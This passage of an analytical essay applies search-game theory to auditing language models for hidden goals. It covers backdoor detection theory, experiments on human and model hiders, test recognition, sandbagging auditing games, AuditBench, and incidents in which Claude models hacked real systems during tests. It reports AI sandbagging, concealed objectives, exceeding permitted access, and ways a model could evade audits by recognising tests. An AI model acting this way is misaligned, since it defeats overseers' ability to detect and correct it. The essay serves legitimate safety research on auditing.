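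Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could take two functions that disagree on very few inputs, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could only guess at random which was the original. The attacker must also commit to the original function before seeing the trigger. An attacker that saw the trigger first could start with a function that already gave an odd answer on that input, then "insert" the backdoor by removing the odd answer.

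If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest failure probability the defender can achieve is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, capped at the one half that comes from guessing. The defender can therefore be almost certain of success exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

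The defender tries to rebuild the original function. They collect the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs and use these to predict the answer on the input in question. They repeat this with many fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, they flag the input. The samples have to be large enough to learn from, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which the backdoored function differs from the original.

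For example, let $d$ be 100 and $\varepsilon$ be one in 100,000. The proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs. About 18 percent of these samples will contain an altered answer, but the majority vote can tolerate this. With enough votes, the proof's bound guarantees the defender at least a 98.5 percent chance of success. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, and the same bound guarantees nothing. So in this game a rarer backdoor is easier to catch, because the defender can learn the normal behaviour without encountering an altered answer.

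This method can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for every class that a computer can learn efficiently. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is even faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor may change at most one answer in $2^{50}$. For the change to be that rare, the trigger must pass through a total of at least 50 questions in the original and backdoored trees. A random input passes through 25 or more questions in the original tree with probability at most $1000/2^{25}$, or 3 in 100,000. The defender can therefore just count the questions and raise the alarm at 25.

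Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, some planted flaws are impossible for any efficient defender to find.

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. There is no attacker in that case, and the "trigger" is whatever indicates that training is over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done, acknowledges that the majority-vote method would transfer badly. The trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, so the assumption of a random draw fails. A new model trained on the suspect model's answers might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Methods that inspect how a model reaches an answer, as the defender does with the decision tree, seem more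 promising to the researchers, but they have few examples of such methods. The developer also has an advantage over the defender in the game because it can observe the whole training process.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

A defender may not need to find the hider. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. They let the attacker choose the input, which Christiano and colleagues had to rule out, but they assume that the correct answers follow a regular pattern that the attacker doesn't control.

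Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong results on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user draws a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the two results. An attacker gains nothing by choosing an $x$ and $y$ that the program gets wrong, because the program is never given that pair. All three steps are correct at least 55 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many values of $u$ is almost always right.

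This works because addition lets the user recover one answer from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no variables. They present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models, though it's hard to see how a user could do the same when asking a model to write a legal brief.

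Restricting how the attacker can plant the flaw also helps the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If ordinary training on those examples teaches the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

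Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacked models followed it with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. When it depended on all 16 numbers in a complicated way, both sides stayed near the chance level of 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which a search would normally have to find. In another experiment, Kaneko had the defender look for likely triggers with an existing search method and label them by watching the model's behaviour. For triggers made up of one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000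 examples.

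## How real hiders and searchers behave

If real hiders have habits or reason only a step or two ahead, a minimax searcher gives up performance for protection it doesn't need, and a prior based on past hiders deserves more weight. Experiments with people and with language models give some idea of how far hiders fall short of the worst case.

### Four boxes in a row

In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller asked students to play a search game. One student hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and another student may open one box. Both know the labels and their order. The labels have no effect on the payoffs, so in minimax play each side picks each box with probability 1/4, and the searcher finds the prize 25 percent of the time.

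Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, reanalysed the results. These are the choices in one of the main versions:

| | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 searchers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Both sides favoured the third box, which has an ordinary label and is not at the end of the row. With these frequencies, a searcher paired with a randomly chosen hider succeeds 32 percent of the time. Neither side made good use of the other's habits. A searcher who always opened the third box would have succeeded 40 percent of the time, while a hider who always used the last box would have lost the prize only 11 percent of the time.

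The pattern held across six similar versions of the game, with 624 hiders and 560 searchers. About 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of searchers chose the third box or its equivalent, which gives searchers a success rate of 28 percent. In two of the versions, the hidden object was a mine that the searcher wanted to avoid. The hider had the advantage in those versions, so the advantage seems to go to whichever player wants the two choices to match.

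People also fall short of minimax play when they hide in pictures. In *Using Visual Salience in Empirical Game Theory* (Li and Camerer, 2019), players chose locations in an image, and searchers won 9 percent of games. *Attention, Strategy, and the Human Mind*, a Caltech thesis on the same games, puts the equilibrium rate at 7 percent and reports that higher stakes did not remove the searchers' advantage. Both sides favoured eye-catching places in the images, whereas they favoured the least conspicuous box in the row of boxes. A searcher who expected hiders to behave the same way in both games could easily look in the wrong places.

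### Steps of reasoning, or a bet

Crawford and Iriberri explain the choices by assuming that people reason a limited number of steps ahead. Everyone starts by imagining a naive player who favours the conspicuous boxes, especially the two ends. A one-step hider avoids those boxes and hides in the third, while a one-step searcher opens one of the end boxes. A two-step player responds to a one-step opponent, so a two-step searcher opens the third box. A two-step hider expects a search at the ends and picks B or the third box with equal probability. Three-step searchers also divide between those two boxes. Three-step hiders, and four-step players on both sides, avoid the third box.

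They estimate that 19 percent of players reason one step ahead, 32 percent two, 24 percent three and 25 percent four. The share of hiders who choose the third box should then be 0.19 + 0.32/2 = 0.35, and the share of searchers 0.32 + 0.24/2 = 0.44, close to the observed 0.37 and 0.46. A model in which players simply like or dislike certain boxes fits slightly better, but it has to assume that hiders feel more strongly than searchers, without explaining why.

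*How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested the explanation on new data. In the experiment, 200 people played hide-and-seek with rows of four or eight boxes, one of which had an odd label. Another 80 people played games with the same labels in which both players wanted to match, or both wanted to differ. Those trying to match chose the odd box more than three-quarters of the time. If the theory is right and the imagined naive player is the same in every game, that player must favour the odd box too. Hiders, searchers and people trying to differ should then choose it at least 31 percent of the time on average in the four-box games, even allowing for mistakes, but they chose it 22 percent of the time.

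The searchers' advantage was also missing in the games most like the original ones. Searchers still favored the ordinary box in the middle, but hiders did not. Based on the counts, searchers would have succeeded about 24 percent of the time if players used the two end boxes equally.

Crawford (2018) replied in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* that even a naive player can tell a matching game from hide-and-seek, so the starting point need not be the same in both games. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting where people will hide in a new setting.

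Wolff (2021), in *The lottery player's fallacy*, proposes a simpler explanation. People conclude, correctly, that no box is better than another, and then pick one as if they were betting on a lottery, forgetting that their opponent may do the same. Wolff asked 140 people to bet on which box the roll of a die would select. When the boxes were labelled A, B, A and A, 41 percent chose the third box. In pooled data from several studies, 33 percent of 339 hiders and 53 percent of 281 searchers also chose it. Bettors and hiders had the same favourite box for seven of eight sets of labels, and for the eighth, the hiders' favourite was one of the bettors' tied favourites. A model that mixed this kind of betting with uniformly random choice predicted behaviour in new games better than the models with steps of reasoning, but only slightly better than plain equilibrium.

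How a searcher can exploit the habit depends on which explanation is right. A hider who reasons about the searcher should move once they expect the search to concentrate on the third box, while one who is only placing a bet might stay there. The data come from students in Israel, the United States and Germany over about two decades, which suggests that the habit is fairly stable when people play for the first time and get no feedback. An intelligent hider with something to lose may have had more practice, and so may not share the habit.

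### What people do when they can see the plan

In *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, DiBerardino and Anderson (2025) had 281 students play against simulated children who hid and searched with fixed probabilities. The screen showed the probability for every room, so the students were in the position of a hider who has read the search plan.

In one case from the experiment, a child searches five rooms with probabilities of 35, 30, 15, 15 and 5 percent. The best reply is to always hide in the last room, where the child looks only 5 percent of the time. The students' choices fitted a mixture of this strategy and a second one, which favors rooms the child is less likely to search, here with probabilities of 5, 10, 25, 25 and 35 percent. A hider who follows the second strategy is found 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one who picks a room at random.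 So the students clearly adapted to the child's search probabilities, but many didn't take full advantage of them.

They were no better as searchers. Many chose each room with the same probability that the child would hide there, which succeeds 26 percent of the time in this example. They would have succeeded 35 percent of the time by always choosing the most likely room. A searcher may therefore fail to make full use of a good prior.

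Players can also change their habits without learning anything about their opponent. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had players switch roles halfway through, without telling them the result of any game. In the four-box games, the share of hiders choosing the odd box rose from 15 to 19 percent, and the share of searchers choosing it fell from 27.5 to 22 percent. The players seemed, to some extent, to be responding to their own earlier choices.

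Professional athletes come closer to minimax play. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Mark Walker and John Wooders, 2001) found that tennis players won points about equally often whichever side they served to, but switched sides too often for the choice to be random. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that penalty takers in football equalised their success rates across sides and showed no such pattern in their choices. It's unclear whether smugglers behave more like students or penalty takers.

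### Randomised patrols at an airport

Security forces use schedules based on this kind of game. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR, which randomly chooses the times and places of vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the terminals that dog teams patrol. The probabilities come from a game in which the attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target, as in the announced plans discussed earlier. They are unequal because some targets matter more than others.

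The developers compared ARMOR's schedules with uniformly random ones by calculating the airport's expected result against a modelled attacker. They also asked the police for their assessment. The calculation can show that a schedule is better if attackers behave as the model assumes, but not whether real attackers behave that way or whether any stayed away.

Deterrence is hard to measure because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would normally face an average of one attempt every ten years, and random patrols would halve that rate if they worked. The probability of ten years without an attempt would be 0.37 if the patrols had no effect and 0.61 if they worked. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the patrols deter attacks would be only 62 percent confident after ten such years. An attacker may also have gone to another airport, in which case the patrols would have protected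 Los Angeles but not the country as a whole.

Police at checkpoints find weapons and drugs much more often than they find terrorists, so they have more data on weapons and drugs. But the number of finds depends on how many cars the police stop as well as how many people carry something illegal, and most of those people are probably not planning an attack.

### Language models as hiders

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had language models play hide-and-seek. In each round, the model picked one of seven hiding places. The searcher was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next choice and always looked in the most likely place. A model that chose uniformly at random would lose 14.3 percent of rounds.

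All the models were versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. West and Potts compared four methods for this further training.

| Further training | Rounds lost, 8 billion parameters | Rounds lost, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.1% | 24.5% |
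| Example answers (Tulu-SFT) | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Examples and preferences (Tulu-DPO) | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Full Tulu method | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Meta's own method | 56.5% | 69.0% |

Every model was more predictable than it should have been, and further training made the models much more so. The trained models also tended to answer "7" when asked for a random number from 0 to 10. When asked for ten numbers at once, they used the numbers more evenly but, like people, rarely repeated one, which also makes the sequence predictable.

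A hider has a harder task when detection probabilities are unequal, because it must choose regions with particular unequal probabilities. Yang and Zhang (2025) report in *Failure to Mix* that language models struggle to do this when asked.

These results probably understate what a current model could do. Llama 3.1 is old, and the models in the game had to produce the randomness themselves, while an agent that can run code can call a random number generator. The searcher also had unusually good information. Even the most predictable model would have lost only 14.3 percent of rounds against a searcher that looked in a random place.

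In the game, the model is also explicitly asked to choose a hiding place. But an unwanted goal picked up in training might show only in certain situations that the model did not choose. Its skill at randomising would then not matter, and a prior based on what the training rewarded would be more useful than one based on where models tend to hide in games.

### Recognising a test

A model that could tell when it was being tested could adapt to an audit without choosing a region. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need.

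They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

Some of the measured ability may come from the choice of records. Every judging model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Differences between the models that wrote the records accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores for records of real use. Li and colleagues also had to use public records, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

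An AUROC of 0.89 is still a long way from reliable recognition. Suppose a model's scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. To recognise 95 percent of tests, it would have to misclassify about 46 percent of real conversations as tests. At an AUROC of 0.76, that figure rises to 74 percent. A model that behaved well whenever it classified a conversation as a test would therefore behave well in much of its real work. It would also miss one test in 20, so it would have a 64 percent chance of missing at least one of 20 independent tests. But these AUROCs are averages over many kinds of test, and a model might recognise one kind almost every time.

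A model may recognise a test when asked about it but not think of it unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. In studies they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in up to a third of one set of runs, and the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for each model the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

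None of these figures shows that a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Li and colleagues leave that question out of their benchmark because methods for measuring it are less developed. The best evidence they cite is from experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed a model's internal signals of being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed. In an audit, a model that recognises the test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

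Recognising tests helps a model evade detection only if the model also changes its behaviour in response. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test prompts and behaves well in a share $c$ of those because it has recognised them. If it would otherwise have revealed itself at a rate $a$, the detection rate falls to $a(1-rc)$. When $r = 0.9$, the rate falls by only 9 percent if $c = 0.1$, but by 90 percent if $c = 1$, and the auditor then needs ten times as many tests. Researchers have measured something like $r$ for many models, but an auditor also needs to know $c$.

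### What a habit is worth to the searcher

How much a searcher gains from a hider's habit depends on the kind of search. The table compares the plan that works best against the habit with the minimax plan. In the first two rows, the hider follows the pooled choices from the four-box experiments. In the last two, the hider uses one of seven places 67 percent of the time and the other six equally often, which makes it about as predictable as the large model with the full Tulu training. Where the searcher can divide effort, the detection rate is 1 and the budget is one unit per place.

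| Search | Best plan for the habit, habit holds | Same plan, hider adapts | Minimax plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, one look | 0.365 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Four boxes, divided effort | 0.643 | 0.569 | 0.632 |
| Seven places, one look | 0.668 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Seven places, divided effort | 0.797 | 0.475 | 0.632 |

A searcher who gets one look gains from relying on the students' habit only if the chance that the hider has adapted is below about 32 percent. For the more predictable hider, the limit is 79 percent. When the searcher can divide effort, relying on the students' habit raises the chance of detection by only 0.011, because a searcher who ignores the habit already puts a fair amount of effort into the popular box. Relying on the more predictable hider's habit raises the chance by 0.165, but lowers it by 0.157 if the hider adapts.

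So an auditor dividing a budget should probably ignore a hider's weak habits and exploit its strong ones, while keeping a minimum share of the budget for every region in case those habits change. Retraining alone could change them. The 70-billion-parameter models in the hide-and-seek game all began as the same base model, but the searcher beat them in 24.5 to 69 percent of rounds, depending on how developers had trained them afterwards. An auditor who learned a model's habits from one version would need to check them again in the next.

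## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

To use a search game, an auditor first has to decide what counts as a region. The obvious regions are the things a model might be hiding, such as an unwanted goal, a dangerous skill, or a situation that triggers bad behaviour. Effort is then staff time and computing power. The detection probability is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often a method misses real hidden goals. Researchers therefore plant behaviours in models and measure how often a method finds them.

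Some features of these audits don't match a search game closely. An open-ended investigation can turn up any behaviour on the list, so it is more like using Schroeder's submarine detectors, which covered several cells at once, than like looking in a single box. Repeated attempts may also all fail for one shared reason. Suppose a method finds 35.5 percent of planted behaviours in one attempt. If it has that chance with every behaviour, and attempts are independent, five attempts find a given behaviour with probability 0.888. But if it always finds some behaviours and never finds the others, four more attempts add nothing, even though the average success rate of a single attempt is the same.

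Search games also leave out false alarms. Let $f$ be the probability that an audit flags a model with nothing to hide. As before, $h$ is the probability that there is a hider and $d$ the probability that the search finds it. Confidence in absence after a clean result is then

$$\frac{(1-h)(1-f)}{(1-h)(1-f) + h(1-d)}.$$

With $h = 0.1$ and $d = 0.632$, the probability that a model that passes the audit is harmless is 96.1 percent if there are no false alarms and 92.4 percent if the audit flags half of all harmless models. False alarms therefore make a clean result less reassuring, in addition to taking time to investigate.

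### Three kinds of hider

A malicious employee, say, or an outsider who slips poisoned text into the training data, may plant a behaviour knowing how developers usually audit. They have to choose the behaviour before the audit starts and can't change the model afterwards. The hider in the one-look and allocation games is in the same position, so the guarantees for those games apply here too.

Training can act like a hider without anyone intending it. If developers retrain a model whenever an audit finds a flaw, the flaws that survive are the ones the audit tends to miss. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws across many models, 900 in region 1 and 100 in region 2. The audit finds 90 percent of the flaws in region 1 and 10 percent of those in region 2, and developers remove every flaw it finds.

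| Rounds of audit and removal | Flaws left in region 1 | Flaws left in region 2 | Share of these that the next audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 82% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 11% |

The developers did well to use the audit, which removed more than 90 percent of the flaws, but it is now a poor measure of those that remain. Anyone who still believed the original 82 percent would trust a clean result far too much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. A test loses its value this way only if it influences training or the choice of which model to release, so a developer can protect a test by keeping it out of both.

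A model that recognises audits can behave well during each test without knowing the plan in advance. In the earlier games, a hider who could anticipate every search and move without penalty could always avoid being found. Choosing tests at random doesn't help against such a model, and neither does keeping them secret beforehand, unless the secrecy makes them harder to recognise. The auditor needs tests that the model can't tell apart from real use.

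Many misaligned goals may not respond to any of this. In those cases the auditor is searching for a lost object, and a Bayesian plan is suitable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists several ways misalignment could arise. A model could pick up a bad habit from the text it first learned from and keep it through later training, or the habit could be a side effect of unbalanced training data in which each example looks harmless. Anthropic saw no reason to expect these kinds of misalignment to be strategic or covert at current levels of ability.

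Anthropic's list also includes poisoned data and models that deliberately produce harmless-looking output. The report accepts that a model could in principle judge the risk of being caught too high, and so do nothing noticeable for months after release. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because earlier failures would probably have given some warning.

An auditor usually can't tell which of these cases applies, and the case can change. For example, an object in region 2 of the table starts out lost by accident, but after two rounds of training it is in the audit's blind spot, just as if someone had put it there.

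### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

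Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with a different objective. Training had prepared the model to conceal its objective, but the model did not change in response to what the teams tried. It was therefore easier to find out than a hider that adapts to the search.

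Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave the hiding side more freedom in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is during a test. A hiding team of three or four people prepared five models, and an auditing team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability unless the input contained a secret password, which the organisers could use to check that the ability was there. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The other three were harmless, but the hiding team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small, trusted model, padded to look larger.

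The tasks were reasoning problems, programming, the security puzzles, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
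|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a trusted model | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors had flagged every model except Cedar, with one hit and three false alarms, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The hit, Oak, was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of its reasoning answers, which were genuine, than of its work on the security puzzles. After phase two they had one hit and two false alarms. The exact percentages probably exaggerate their confidence, since to win they had to give at least 90 percent to every sandbagger and at most 50 percent to every harmless model.

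The auditors' mistake about Yew shows how a prior can mislead an auditor even when nothing is hidden. They had full access to the trusted model that Yew was copied from, but they expected the models under test to be more capable than the trusted one, so they found Yew's ordinary errors suspicious.

Each method's success seems to have depended on whether the hiding team could prepare for it. The team could train its models against the kinds of prompts and transcript checks it expected, and those methods failed. The rules forbade training against methods that read a model's internal activity, because the organisers wanted these to represent tests that a developer had kept out of training. One such method was a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise signs of deception. Cedar scored high on the probes across many tasks, more consistently than any other model, but the auditors didn't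 trust the probes enough to act on them. The hiding team had correctly guessed that double negatives would set the probes off, and these caused false alarms.

The organisers allowed training only after they had seen the results of phase one, and the hiding team could not change its models in between. The auditors trained each model they had time for on a single correct answer to a task. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors identified it with confidence. The game therefore tested prompting and transcript reading against an adaptive hider, but it did not test training under the same conditions. Training might work less well against a team that expected it, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be unusually easy to unlock this way.

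An earlier trial game gives some idea of how much the hiding team's adaptation hurt the auditors. In the trial, the hiding team made only a token effort, and the auditors had 40 person-hours. They caught one of two sandbaggers, were moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The hiding team learned from the trial and made its sandbaggers imitate the mistakes of a real weaker model. In the final game, the auditors did far worse despite having four times as long for the first phase. The harmless models had also acquired their odd habits by then, so the sandbaggers' adaptation explains only part of the difference.

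### The task nobody got to

The auditors missed Oak because of how they divided their time. The final game had 21 combinations of model and task to judge, so the 80 person-hours of phase two came to less than four per combination. The auditors never got round to training any model on the security puzzles or tic-tac-toe, and did not train Yew at all. At least nine of the 21 combinations therefore went without training, the auditors' best test, including the only one where Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues ran that test afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

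The auditors' suspicion of Oak on the security puzzles had meanwhile dropped from 75 to 45 percent. In a search game with one hider in one region, this would be a mistake, because failing to find the hider elsewhere can only make an unsearched region more likely. The drop makes more sense for a model that might sandbag everywhere, like Cedar, because if Oak shows no sign of sandbagging on three tasks, it probably isn't sandbagging on all four. A clean result in one region should therefore reassure an auditor about another only if the flaw is likely to be broad, and an adaptive hider would choose a narrow one.

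Training also worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer brought out both sandbaggers' full ability on the task, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train it this way without deciding whether it had been sandbagging.

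### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Five models and one auditing team are too few to estimate a detection probability. Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know which behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, which can audit the same model repeatedly, starting afresh each time.

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, all made from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour comes in four versions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 fictional documents describing a model that behaves this way. All of them were then trained further to stop them from confessing, which worked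 better in half of the models than in the rest.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under test and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each tool on each model, for a total of 896.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the auditor found the behaviour |
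|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Answers with a forced opening, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates depend heavily on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. The easiest models to audit had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Across all tools, audits of these models succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 22.2 percent for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. In the latter group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance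 with 224 runs per tool. An auditor who used the detection rate from the easy models would badly overestimate the chance of finding a behaviour in the hard ones, and nobody knows which group models with real hidden goals resemble.

The detection rates also depend on the auditor using the tool. When the auditor had the raw-text tool but no second model to write prompts, in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. In other cases the auditor misread the evidence it had. One model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour. A method's detection probability may therefore rise simply because the auditor gets better.

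AuditBench tests auditing against models that have taken precautions more than against models that have adapted to the auditor's methods. The models were trained not to confess, using many prompts meant to extract a confession. Some of these prompts forced the opening of the answer, so the training overlapped somewhat with the auditing tools. Otherwise, nobody trained the models against the methods that would later examine them, whereas the tool designers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. The searcher therefore moved last, the reverse of the order that causes concern in search games.

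*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later used AuditBench to test a new method that trains only a limited number of a model's parameters. It first screened 13 AuditBench models, keeping those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Seven passed, and the method worked on all of them.

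Such screening makes sense for checking that a method works at all, but it removes models that show their behaviour only rarely, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to catch. The method succeeded on all seven remaining models, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 percent. If it had failed on all six excluded models, its overall success rate would have been 54 percent.

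### What a clean audit can rule out

Real audits give some idea of what happens outside these games. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models a real connection.

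Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth because it left out another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. An incomplete list of regions to search seems enough to explain the miss, without assuming an intelligent hider. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Such incidents are also rare enough for a small sample to miss. If each of the first three incidents was in one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 of the original 141,000 would have had a 20% chance of including at least one. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. If it also trains its models until they pass, those tests will become less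 informative, as in the earlier table.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It calls severe misalignment across a wide range of situations very unlikely. Its claim about misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances is weaker. It says the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the narrow circumstance could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. That circumstance covers most of the model's real work, so an auditor can't treat it as one small region among many.

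Much of Anthropic's argument rests on the claim that its models probably can't get around oversight unnoticed. To see how much this matters, suppose again that the auditor starts out 90 percent confident that a model has no hidden goal. An audit finds such a goal 90 percent of the time if the model can't hide it and never if the model can. If there is a 5 percent chance that a model with a hidden goal could hide it, a clean audit raises the auditor's confidence to 98.4 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, confidence rises only to 94.2 percent, and more testing of the same kind would hardly change that.

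The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

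For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions. But if the review is right, today's audits are reassuring mostly because the models are weak at hiding, and only partly because the search is strong. That would be a reason to expect less reassurance from the same audits as models improve.

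*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, raises similar worries. It draws on 25 interviews to assess how auditing and monitoring are likely to change. In a personal note on that work, Jordan Taylor writes that auditors can usually find planted goals today if the model is aware of them, but that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. That condition may help explain why the sandbagging game went so badly for the auditors. The hiding team trained the behaviour in directly, so Cedar and Oak may not have been clearly aware that they were sandbagging, in which case they had little to admit.

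### Which practical rules hold up

Search theory suggests several rules for auditors, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best-supported rule is to report the detection rate for the region where detection is worst, as well as the average. Two sets of AuditBench results show why. One planted behaviour makes models withhold information if animals might come to harm, and another makes them agree with users who are wrong.

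| Method | Animal welfare | Agreeing with users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 60 of 64 runs | 17 of 64 runs | 60.2% |
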